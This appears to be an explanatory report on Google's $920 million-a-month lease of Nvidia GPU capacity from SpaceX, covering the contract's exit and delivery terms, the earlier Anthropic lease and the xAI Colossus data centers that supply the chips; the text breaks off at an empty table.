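# Google's $920 million-a-month computing deal with SpaceX

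## The two companies, the computing hardware and the course of events

Google pays SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, $920 million a month to use computers that run AI models. The payments run from October 2026 through June 2029 and will total about $30 billion if neither side ends the contract early. Google gets access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips and the ordinary processors, memory and other parts that go with them, according to Babu (2026), in *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*.

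Moon (2026) reported in *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* that the chips are in the data centers of xAI, Musk's AI company. The deal is slightly strange because xAI's models compete with Google's, and Google rents out computers itself.

### The chips, and what it means to rent them

An AI model such as Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok is a very large collection of numbers. To produce one word of an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by much of that collection, and repeats the process for the next word. An ordinary processor (a CPU) is slow at this because it has a modest number of powerful cores, suited to long, varied sequences of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple cores that do the same calculation on different numbers at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires much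 the same arithmetic, and AI researchers later adopted them. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use.

Google also designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit, or TPU. (A tensor is, roughly, a block of numbers.) The TPU gives up some of the GPU's flexibility. Its core is a grid of multipliers that pass results directly to their neighbors, so the chip accesses memory less often. Google uses TPUs for its own models and also rents or sells them to others. TPUs and GPUs need different low-level software, so moving a program from one to the other takes work, although common programming tools now hide much of the difference. Google is renting Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX.

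Making a model is called training. The chips process an enormous body of text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's numbers slightly so that its predictions improve. A big training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need to be close together on a very fast network because they constantly exchange results. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Each request occupies a few chips for a short time, but requests arrive continuously, and the total cost grows with every new customer. Google has said it wants SpaceX's chips to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, which sounds much more like inference than training.

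People in the industry call all of this "compute" and talk about buying it in blocks. The glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus for its share sale, uses the word for the specialized processors and the networking, storage and power systems around them. Power matters enough that companies often describe a data center by its electricity supply rather than its chip count. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute by the middle of 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

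Renting compute means running your own software on machines that someone else owns, powers, cools and repairs. The customer's engineers connect over a network, load their models and data, and use the machines much as they would use their own. When the contract ends, the hardware stays in place and still belongs to its owner. Google keeps ownership of everything it loads onto the machines, including its models and data, so SpaceX does not get a copy of Gemini through the deal.

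Google has rented a block of GPUs for 33 months at a flat monthly fee, whereas a small company might rent eight by the hour and stop when it has finished.

### How a rocket company came to own AI data centers

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and became known for its reusable rockets. It then used them to launch Starlink, a network of about 9,600 satellites that had roughly 10.3 million internet subscribers at the end of March 2026. The rocket and satellite businesses do not need hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

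SpaceX's data centers came from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. To train Grok, xAI built a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and then a second group of sites, Colossus II, in Memphis and just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

SpaceX acquired these data centers through two mergers. On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, and X along with it. All three were under common control, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as though the other two had always belonged to it. Its restated figures for 2025 therefore include the revenue and losses of xAI and X, which it did not own that year.

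SpaceX reports its AI computing, Grok and X together as its AI segment. In 2025 the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) of $12.7 billion. Capital expenditure on rockets and satellites combined was $8.0 billion, so by this measure SpaceX was already putting more money into AI than into space before it went public in June.

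SpaceX told investors that it was combining the businesses partly to put computing in orbit. It argued that electricity generation on Earth is growing too slowly for AI and that satellites in the right orbit get almost continuous sunlight, so it plans to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028. For its data centers on the ground, it argued that a lab that owns its compute can train models faster and more cheaply than one that depends on outside suppliers.

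Leasing the same compute to Grok's competitors is somewhat at odds with that, but SpaceX disclosed this to investors. In its May 20 prospectus, it described providing "select compute capacity to third-party customers", a passage the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, and named the AI company Anthropic as the example.

### Google as a customer

Google, which belongs to the holding company Alphabet, also rents computers to other businesses through its cloud division, including Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Its Gemini models compete with Grok and with Anthropic's Claude. Since SpaceX began leasing out its data centers, the two companies have therefore competed in both AI models and computer rental. The business site Pulse 2.0, in *SpaceX*, dates an earlier cloud services partnership between them to 2021.

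On paper, Google looks like the company least likely to need this deal. Some estimates make it the largest single owner of AI compute in the world, as TechCrunch noted in *Google will pay SpaceX $920M per month for compute* (2026). When the deal became public, Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $180 billion to $190 billion for 2026 and expected to spend significantly more in 2027. It had just announced an $80 billion sale of shares to help pay for this. Google's payments to SpaceX come to about $11 billion a year, or roughly 6% of the 2026 figure. The comparison is loose because rent and capital expenditure are different kinds of spending, but Google could easily afford the deal.

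### The sequence in 2026

The terms are public mainly because SpaceX was about to sell shares in a stock market listing, and a company doing that has to tell investors about contracts of this size.

- May 3: SpaceX signs a contract with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The date comes from the newsletter writer capefearadvisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a close reading of the filings.
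- May 20: SpaceX's prospectus becomes public, with the Anthropic contract in it.
- June 5: SpaceX and Google sign their agreement. SpaceX discloses it the same day in a free writing prospectus, a short supplement that a company may issue while its offering is under way. It is the second such agreement with an AI competitor in a matter of weeks, as Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) put it. Germany's financial regulator also approves SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) that day, so small investors in Europe get their documents just as the Google news breaks.
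- June 12: SpaceX shares begin trading on Nasdaq.
- June to September: SpaceX brings Google's capacity online in stages, for a reduced fee.
- September 30: the deadline for the full number of GPUs. If SpaceX missed it, Google could, after a month's grace, walk away or pay for fewer chips.
- October: the full $920 million a month begins.
- November 28: Musk writes on X that Google is interested in renting more.

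After December 31, either company may end the contract on 90 days' notice.

The deal seems to have continued past the September deadline. In late November, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026) described Google as already paying the $920 million a month, which suggests that the fee had not dropped because of a shortfall by SpaceX.

Musk's statement of November 28 was less specific than the headlines about it. Replying to a user on X who had compared Google with Anthropic as customers, he said he wasn't sure which would buy more, but that Google "has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". He gave no quantity, price or date. Google did not answer a request for comment that Bloomberg sent outside business hours, and Popa had no independent confirmation that the companies were in talks. The claim rests on the word of Musk, who runs the listed company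 selling the compute and benefits when investors think its data centers are in demand. It may well be true. SpaceX will certainly have space to fill, with more than $74 billion planned for new facilities in Texas and Arizona, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Google eyes more SpaceX computing capacity, Musk says*.

### What the deal left open

The contract's $30 billion value is the monthly fee multiplied by 33 months, but SpaceX may receive less, because the right to leave on 90 days' notice takes effect long before month 33. SpaceX's accounts give some indication of how large the shortfall could be. Babu estimates that the Google and Anthropic contracts, both signed in the second quarter, are together worth more than $70 billion if they run to the end. When SpaceX reported its second-quarter results in August, all the cloud agreements it had signed that quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted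 sales, about a fifth of the $70 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

Google's need for the chips is harder to explain than Anthropic's. Anthropic was very short of compute and raised its customers' usage limits on the day it announced its own SpaceX deal. Google called its purchase short-term "bridge capacity", meaning it would cover demand until Google's own new capacity is ready. That is plausible and fits a contract with an early exit. But if Musk is right that Google sought more capacity two months into paying the full fee, the gap looks less likely to be brief.

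The rentals' effect on xAI is the hardest thing to judge. By capefearadvisors' count, the two contracts call for roughly 435,000 GPUs, in data centers where xAI also has to train Grok. A skeptical interpretation is that Grok has too few users to fill the machines and that xAI is becoming a supplier of computing to the labs it set out to beat. A more favorable one is that the rентals pay for construction xAI will want later. The notice clause also benefits SpaceX. Musk wrote in May, about the Anthropic lease, that if compute became very tight, SpaceX "might need it back".

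Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking Starlink. That total combines the computing leases with Grok and Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought, so it doesn't show how much the leases alone earned. It also covers July to September, before Google owed the full fee.

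## What the contract requires of Google and SpaceX

Outsiders know the terms of the contract from a few sentences in SpaceX's June 5 filing, most of which SmokingJoe (2026) copied into a post on the forum Free Republic, *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. Google would pay about $30 billion if the contract runs to the end. But depending on how you read one sentence about ending the contract early, Google was bound to pay either about $5.5 billion or about half that at the full rate.

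SpaceX told investors that the capacity includes "approximately" 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The contract presumably gives an exact number, because Google's rights if delivery is late depend on what SpaceX calls "the committed amount". Through September, SpaceX was to add the chips in stages for "a reduced fee". From October, Google owes $920 million a month. As far as the disclosed terms show, that fee is flat, so Google pays the same amount however much it uses the chips.

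Google also keeps "ownership of, and intellectual property rights in, its content", its AI models and its data. Cloud contracts nearly always include a term like this, but it matters more here because SpaceX makes a competing model. If a SpaceX engineer copied Gemini off the machines, Google would have a strong legal claim. But ownership doesn't stop anyone from looking, so Google also has to rely on encryption, limits on who can log in, and confidentiality terms. SpaceX disclosed nothing about any of these.

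### If SpaceX delivered late

SpaceX had until September 30, plus a one-month grace period, to give Google access to all of the GPUs. If it still fell short, Google could "immediately terminate the agreement or accept the number of GPUs provided", according to the filing Babu quoted. If Google accepted fewer GPUs, it would pay proportionally less.

If SpaceX had delivered only 88,000 GPUs, four-fifths of the total, Google could have ended the deal at the end of October without the usual 90 days' notice. Alternatively, it could have kept the 88,000 and paid $736 million a month, which would have cut the value of the full contract from $30.4 billion to $24.3 billion.

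Google alone could choose whether to keep a partly finished cluster or walk away. But SpaceX disclosed no penalty for lateness beyond the lost fees, so if Google walked away, it might have had to find other chips quickly and without compensation. If the shortfall was modest, Google would probably have done better to take the smaller cluster at the lower price.

The full fee starts on October 1, but the grace period runs until about October 30. If SpaceX were late, Google could therefore be a month into the full-price period without the full number of chips. SpaceX didn't disclose what Google would owe for that month, or how much time Google would then have to decide.

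Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, also noted that nobody had confirmed how this clause interacts with the general right to leave. The two most likely apply one after the other. Late delivery would have let Google leave immediately from about the end of October, while the general right requires notice and starts with the new year. If Google had accepted fewer chips in November at the lower fee, it would presumably still have had the general right.

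Google probably never had to choose, since Popa said in late November that it was paying the full amount. The clause has no obvious use after that. If a third of the GPUs broke down in 2028, Google would need another term of the contract to get its money back.

### How much Google has to pay

The contract's headline value is $30.36 billion, which is $920 million a month for the 33 months from October 2026 through June 2029. The sentences that SmokingJoe copied include the monthly fee and the dates but no total.

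Some reports, including one from Asianet Newsable, gave a total of $29.4 billion because they counted 32 months. Subtracting October 2026 from June 2029 gives 32, but Google pays for both October and June, which makes 33 payments. Tech Jack Solutions also counted 32 and concluded that any total above $30 billion must depend on fee increases that SpaceX had not confirmed, but the 33rd payment brings the total above $30 billion without any increase.

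The headline value assumes that neither company ends the contract early. A more cautious measure is the firm commitment, the amount Google must pay even if it gives notice as soon as it can. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors calculated this soon after the filing. On this analysis, Google cannot give notice until the start of January 2027, and the 90-day notice period would then run to April 1. By then it would have paid the full fee for October through March. Six months at $920 million is $5.52 billion, or 18% of the headline value.

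The newsletter calls this a ceiling, meaning the most Google could have to pay under the disclosed terms. The Anthropic contract has the same notice period but no waiting time before it. Adding that contract brings the combined ceiling to about $9 billion, compared with a headline total of roughly $75 billion. SpaceX (2026) later reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales, which is more than the ceiling but much closer to it than to the headline total.

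The newsletter's basic reasoning seems right, but it depends on reading the exit clause to mean that neither side can give notice before January. SpaceX wrote that after December 31 the agreement "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice". Read literally, this means that the termination, not the notice, has to come after December 31. Google could then have given notice in early October and left on January 1, having paid the full fee for three months, or $2.76 billion.

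The full contract probably specifies which of these the parties meant, but press accounts don't help much. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) describes a right to walk away on 90 days' notice from 2027, which fits both readings.

By December the difference had become small. If Google had given notice on December 5, and if the contract allowed it, the 90 days would have ended on March 5. Google's full-rate payments would have totaled about $4.75 billion, less than $1 billion below the newsletter's figure. Neither company has announced that it is leaving, and Musk's account of Google's plans suggests that Google will stay.

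The newsletter has less support for calling $5.5 billion generous and saying the real figure is lower. The calculation starts in October, so it omits whatever Google paid during the ramp from June through September. SpaceX hasn't published the ramp fee, but if it averaged a quarter of the full rate over those four months, it would add $920 million to the total.

The same piece claims that Google owes nothing before delivery, and a follow-up by capefearadvisors said Google's "first dollar" depended on SpaceX providing all 110,000 GPUs by the deadline. This is hard to reconcile with a reduced fee for capacity that arrives in stages. Google presumably owed something once the first batch was running, and even after a missed deadline it could have kept paying for a smaller cluster.

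Google must pay the full published price for at least three months, because its ramp ended in September and it could not leave until at least three months later. The newsletter is therefore also wrong to argue that the firm period in both contracts is the ramp, and that the customers are sure to pay only for months without a published price. That is roughly true of Anthropic, which could give notice from the day it signed.

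So $5.5 billion is a reasonable estimate of Google's firm commitment at the full rate, provided that SpaceX delivered and that notice could not be given before January. That figure applies only to the earliest exit. The table gives Google's full-rate payments for some later exits, rounded to whole months.

| Date of notice | End of contract | Months at the full fee | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
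| January 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | 6 | $5.5 billion |
| July 1, 2027 | September 29, 2027 | 12 | $11.0 billion |
| January 1, 2028 | March 31, 2028 | 18 | $16.6 billion |
| July 1, 2028 | September 29, 2028 | 24 | $22.1 billion |
| No notice | June 30, 2029 | 33 | $30.4 billion |

On any given day in 2027 or 2028, Google is bound only for the next 90 days, which costs it about $2.8 billion. Valuing the contract at $30 billion assumes that Google will want these chips until the middle of 2029 and that SpaceX will be willing to keep renting them out. That may prove correct, but neither company has promised to continue that long.

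### What SpaceX did not disclose

The Next Web pointed out that SpaceX did not specify which data center Google would use. SpaceX also didn't name the chip, so the number 110,000 is only a rough measure of the computing power Google would get. Several generations of Nvidia GPUs are in use, and a newer one can do several times the work of an older one.

Estimates of the cluster's size vary accordingly. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore put it at well over 100 megawatts, assuming the chips are H200s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. capefearadvisors put it at about 200 megawatts. It is also not public whether SpaceX must ever replace the chips with newer ones. If it doesn't have to, Google will be paying the same fee in 2029 for hardware that is almost three years older.

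The service guarantees are missing too. Cloud providers usually promise in their contracts that the machines will work for a certain share of the time, and set out what the customer gets if they don't. Google, for example, promises that Dataflow, one of its own data-processing services, will be available at least 99.5% of the time each month, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime. If Google misses the target, the customer's only remedy is credits.

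Google may or may not have obtained similar terms from SpaceX. At $920 million a month, an outage of the whole cluster would cost Google about $1.3 million in fees per hour, or $31 million per day. If credits were the only remedy, Google could recover some of those fees but would get no compensation for the service its Gemini customers had lost.

Partial failures are probably the more common problem. In a cluster this large, some GPUs are always broken, so the contract needs to specify whether "access" to 110,000 GPUs means installed or working GPUs, and how quickly SpaceX has to make repairs. These terms affect how much of the $920 million SpaceX keeps.

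SpaceX was summarizing a commercial contract for prospective investors, and companies tend to keep such terms private when they can, so their absence isn't suspicious in itself. The published sentences also include no option for Google to add more chips, so the extra compute Musk mentioned in November would probably need a new agreement, or at least an amendment.

### Why each side might want a short exit

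The right to leave in 90 days has a fairly clear appeal for Google. Google called the SpaceX chips "bridge capacity", and it wouldn't want to be committed to renting them after its own data centers open. Leaving would cost it about three months' fees. Even if Google stays, the right would help it negotiate a lower price if rents fall, as they usually do for a given chip when better ones appear, although a shortage can reverse that.

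SpaceX's reasons for accepting an early exit are less obvious. A business that rents out expensive equipment normally wants customers who are committed to paying for years, partly because banks will lend against those payments. capefearadvisors pointed out that SpaceX had to spend first, possibly several billion dollars if the cluster was new, and would start earning the full fee only in October. An early exit would leave SpaceX with any costs the fees had not yet covered.

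If the deal ends, SpaceX keeps the chips and can use them for Grok or rent them to someone else. Musk has said of the Anthropic lease that SpaceX might need that capacity back. SpaceX can also use its right to end the contract to renegotiate the price. If rents rise, it can tell Google to pay more or give up the chips.

The two companies would want to leave in opposite circumstances. If compute became very scarce, SpaceX would have the most reason to take its chips back, and Google would have the most trouble replacing them. If there were a glut, Google could leave when SpaceX would struggle to find another customer for 110,000 GPUs. The companies chose not to sign a long, binding contract, which would have protected Google in a shortage and SpaceX in a glut.

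Google and SpaceX can probably take the risk because each has a fallback. Google has its TPUs and a great deal of other hardware, and it can shift inference to other machines gradually, which would be much harder with a big training run. SpaceX could use the chips to train its own models.

The waiting period until December 31 trades a little flexibility for security. It guaranteed SpaceX at least a few months at the full fee after the work of preparing the cluster, and stopped SpaceX from ending Google's access during the autumn. Anthropic got no such protection, although The Next Web gave its contract the same December date. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported only that either party could end that contract with 90 days' notice.

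## The Anthropic contract that came first

Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's computers about a month before Google did. Under the terms SpaceX published on May 20, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies had amended the deal several times by October, and Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, more than three times Google's fee.

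### From one data center to two

Anthropic announced its deal with SpaceX on May 6 at its developer conference in San Francisco, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic was taking all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available "within the month".

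Accounts give the signing date as either May 3 or May 6. In the prospectus passage Willison quoted, SpaceX wrote only that it entered into the agreements "in May 2026". The companies most likely signed on May 3, the date capefearadvisors gives, and announced the deal three days later. They may also have signed on more than one date, since SpaceX referred to "agreements" and the deal grew after the announcement.

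The growth began almost at once. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its compute, wrote on X that the company would also add GB200s, a newer type of Nvidia chip, at Colossus II throughout June. SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 described about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. If Colossus 1 still supplied about 220,000 of them, Anthropic had added roughly 100,000 at Colossus II, nearly as many as Google was about to rent.

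SpaceX told investors that it was making money from "unused compute capacity" and expected to sign similar contracts. It signed the Google contract 16 days later. Musk gave much the same reason in an X post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, saying he was "ok leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic" because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus II. That explains the Colossus 1 lease well, but it is less convincing as a reason for renting out part of Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5 at the time.

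### Why Anthropic needed the chips

Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and Morningstar reported that it had been rationing access. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Brown said the SpaceX capacity would go mainly to running Claude for subscribers.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic loosened three limits, including two on Claude Code, its programming tool. It doubled the allowance that subscribers on its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans get for each five-hour period, and it stopped cutting the allowance of Pro and Max subscribers at busy times.

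The third change raised the usage limits for developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each developer can send to the model (input) and receive from it (output) per minute, with higher caps for higher tiers of customer. For the lowest tier, the input cap rose from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute and the output cap from 8,000 to 80,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center for 220,000 GPUs*. For the highest tier, the input cap rose fivefold and the output cap doubled. Output caps probably rose less because output takes more computing time per token, since a model can process many input tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

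Most of SpaceX's chips can't have been serving Claude users on May 6, so Anthropic presumably raised the limits using capacity it already had, knowing more would arrive within weeks. It also credited its other recent compute deals.

Those other deals were much bigger, but slower. Amazon was to supply up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Google and the chip company Broadcom would supply another 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. SpaceX offered only 0.3 gigawatts at first, but Anthropic could use it that month. Google later gave much the same reason for its own deal with SpaceX.

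Anthropic also expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of computing in orbit with SpaceX. This was useful publicity for SpaceX a few weeks before its share sale, but it didn't oblige Anthropic to buy anything.

### The short term that Musk said he wanted

On May 28, Musk described the contract on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and that "if compute gets super ...", according to capefearadvisors.

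Taken literally, Musk's description meant 180 fixed days followed by 90 days of notice, or about nine months. That doesn't match SpaceX's May 20 prospectus, which mentioned no fixed period. Under the prospectus's wording, either side could have given notice immediately and ended the contract 90 days later.

SpaceX then changed the wording. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the same newsletter's later comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that the final prospectus allowed notice only "after the initial three-month period". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been giving the shortest time the lease could last, in which case "thereafter" was a slip.

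The new wording raises the amount that Anthropic was certain to pay. The newsletter put the maximum under the original terms at about $3.8 billion, which is three months of notice at $1.25 billion a month. Even that was too high, because a customer that gave notice in early May would have paid the reduced fee for most of the three months. Under the final terms, Anthropic, like Google, had to wait before it could give notice. It couldn't do so until about August or leave until about early November, so it owed the full fee for July through October, or $5 billion, plus the reduced fees for May and June. This raises the two customers' combined firm commitment from about $9 billion to at least $10.5 billion.

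Some evidence supports Musk's claim that SpaceX wanted the short term. On May 29, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements, which would have made them public. A company generally has to file contracts that its business substantially depends on. SpaceX answered on June 1 that its business didn't substantially depend on the agreements, because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models, and because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. It added that it had negotiated for the termination clause partly to have this flexibility.

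SpaceX had an interest in giving that answer, because a short notice period helped it keep the contract private. But the answer fits Musk's remark that he might want the chips back, and Anthropic, which was short of compute, had little reason to ask for a lease that SpaceX could end so quickly.

Musk also seemed to suggest a condition based on Anthropic's conduct. Earlier in the year he had called its AI "misanthropic and evil". After the deal he wrote that nobody he met at the company had "set off my evil detector", and that "so long as they engage in critical self-examination, Claude will probably be good". This reads more like an opinion of Claude than a term of the lease, and nothing in the published terms depends on how Anthropic behaves. SpaceX has little need for such a clause, because once the fixed period is over it can give notice for any reason, including a change in Musk's opinion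 of Anthropic.

### A much larger contract by October

The registration statement that Anthropic published on October 26 for its own stock market listing described a different deal. The companies had "entered into and amended several agreements" between May and October. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Its spending would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

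The deal probably grew in more than one step. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says Reuters had earlier seen a confidential draft in which Anthropic put the maximum at $84.5 billion, already almost double the roughly $45 billion implied by SpaceX's May terms.

Anthropic also accepted a longer fixed period. It has two agreements, and neither side can cancel the first until January 2027 or the second until March 2027. After that, the 90 days' notice applies again, so the earliest Anthropic could leave is early April for the first and about the end of May for the second.

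Anthropic hasn't published how the $3.1 billion a month divides between the two agreements. But if SpaceX delivers on time and Anthropic gives notice on both as early as it can, Anthropic will owe the full amount for December through March. That is $12.4 billion, plus the cost of the second agreement in April and May. Anthropic's firm commitment is now more than twice Google's.

SpaceX has given something up too. It can't take the chips back before April, however tight compute gets this winter.

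The $120.5 billion total is slightly too large for a contract that ends in May 2029, as the original did. At $3.1 billion a month, the 30 months from December 2026 through May 2029 come to $93 billion. That leaves $27.5 billion for May through November 2026, but those seven months would have cost only $21.7 billion even at the full rate. Cape Fear Advisors made a similar calculation and concluded that either the contract now ends later in 2029, or "up to" includes money that Anthropic may never spend.

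The terms don't seem to have changed again since October. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported the same total, monthly fee and notice period on November 10 in *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), an article on an Anthropic filing.

SpaceX's investors would have had trouble learning any of this from the company. In August, SpaceX wrote that its cloud agreements in general have an initial period of "a number of months" before the right to give notice begins. No SpaceX filing between the June prospectus and the end of October named Anthropic. The new terms became public because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Google's parent has been listed for years and has no similar occasion to describe the SpaceX contract, so if Google expands it, as Musk suggested in November, the details could stay private for some time.

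### What short-term compute costs Anthropic

On November 2, Anthropic updated its filing with third-quarter results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue reached $17.0 billion, but growth had slowed and the company was making an operating loss again. The loss was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

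*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave two main causes for the loss. The company had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year commitments. It also had $2.0 billion of non-cash charges from a donation-matching program.

The $5.0 billion is the whole bill for short-term compute, and Anthropic would have paid a good part of it under longer contracts too. The company hasn't published the difference in price. If the same compute had been about 11% cheaper, Anthropic would have avoided the loss. The donation charges also contributed to the loss, and without them Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

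But it made the business less profitable. Compute and infrastructure expenses rose 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents.

Anthropic didn't name the suppliers of this compute, but SpaceX probably accounts for most of it. In the same quarter, SpaceX received about $5.03 billion from a client it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic on October 29. The newsletter declined to go further than Bloomberg's report, reasonably, because the two companies may not count the same things. Still, the amounts are very close, and Customer B's average of $1.68 billion a month is between the monthly fees in the June and October contracts, as you would expect while SpaceX was adding capacity.

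Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would end the SpaceX contract first, because its monthly cost is higher than the average monthly cost of any other supplier Anthropic names and it is the only contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

That is a reasonable guess if the new capacity arrives on time. But about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's future commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or come with a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. It also has roughly $46 billion of firmer long-term commitments for the twelve months ending then, so it won't depend on SpaceX alone. It could still need SpaceX's chips well after it is free to leave, and SpaceX could then ask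 for a higher price.

### The two contracts compared

Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic did on the June terms, although the two may be renting different chips. Google can also enforce a delivery deadline, but SpaceX has not disclosed a similar deadline for Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | $920 million |
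| GPUs | About 325,000 | Not known | About 110,000 |
| Length | Through May 2029 | Into 2029 | Through June 2029 |
| Exit | 90 days' notice after the first three months | 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 | 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026 |
| Firm commitment at the full rate | About $5 billion | At least $12.4 billion from December 2026 | About $5.5 billion, if notice has to wait until January |
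| Delivery clause | None known | None known; Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026 | All GPUs by September 30, plus a month's grace; otherwise Google may leave or pay for fewer |

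## The data centers that supply the capacity

Google's GPUs are almost certainly at Colossus II, the newer of xAI's two complexes around Memphis, and SpaceX probably delivered them on time. The evidence for both is indirect. Colossus II gets much of its electricity from gas turbines that xAI installed without air-pollution permits. A federal judge has allowed a lawsuit over the turbines to go ahead.

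### The two sites

The first Colossus, now often called Colossus 1, is in a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. xAI opened it in 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and later added H200s and some newer GB200s. Anthropic, which now rents all of it, puts its capacity at 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Each cabinet holds 64 GPUs, too many for fans to cool well, so pipes carry liquid directly to the chips. The network matters almost as much as the cooling, because a slow one leaves expensive chips idle during training until data arrives. Nvidia said in October 2024 that its Ethernet equipment let Colossus use 95% of the network's theoretical capacity, compared with 60% for ordinary Ethernet, though this is partly advertising because Nvidia sells the equipment.

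Colossus II occupies a converted warehouse in Memphis and more buildings in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI also generates power. Its chips are mostly GB200s and GB300s. Nvidia connects 72 of these in one rack so closely that software can treat them almost as a single processor. Each rack draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. SpaceX (2026) told investors on its August 4 earnings call that it would build exclusively with Nvidia from now on, because it considers Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, the best available.

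Both sites use Tesla Megapacks, batteries about the size of a shipping container. In a training run, tens of thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand can jump or drop by many megawatts in a fraction of a second. Turbines can't adjust that fast, so the batteries absorb the difference. Google says it wants the chips for serving users, which should produce a steadier load.

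### How xAI built them so quickly

SpaceX said in its prospectus that it built the first cluster at Colossus in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91 days. It compared these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site.

The company saved much of that time by moving into existing buildings and not waiting for the local utility to supply all the power. At Colossus, xAI parked generators outside the factory and rented what Musk later said was about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Crews could then install servers while the permanent systems were still under construction. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

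The comparison with two years slightly favors SpaceX, because that benchmark is for a site built from nothing, while SpaceX's figures are for the first cluster in a building that already had walls and a roof. Four months is still very fast. A hundred thousand H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, and most companies couldn't have installed that much equipment in an empty factory in that time.

Part of the speed also came from starting the turbines before having permits for them, which is why xAI is now in court.

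Musk said in August that SpaceX plans to keep far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than its GPUs need. GPUs cost so much more than everything around them, he said, that it makes sense to have the rest ready first. SpaceX also casts its own turbine blades, capefearadvisors noted in an October analysis of the company's targets.

### Capacity in gigawatts

SpaceX reports its computing capacity as "nameplate compute", which it defines in its second-quarter report as the number of GPUs installed at the end of the period multiplied by their all-in power draw.

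| Date | Nameplate compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
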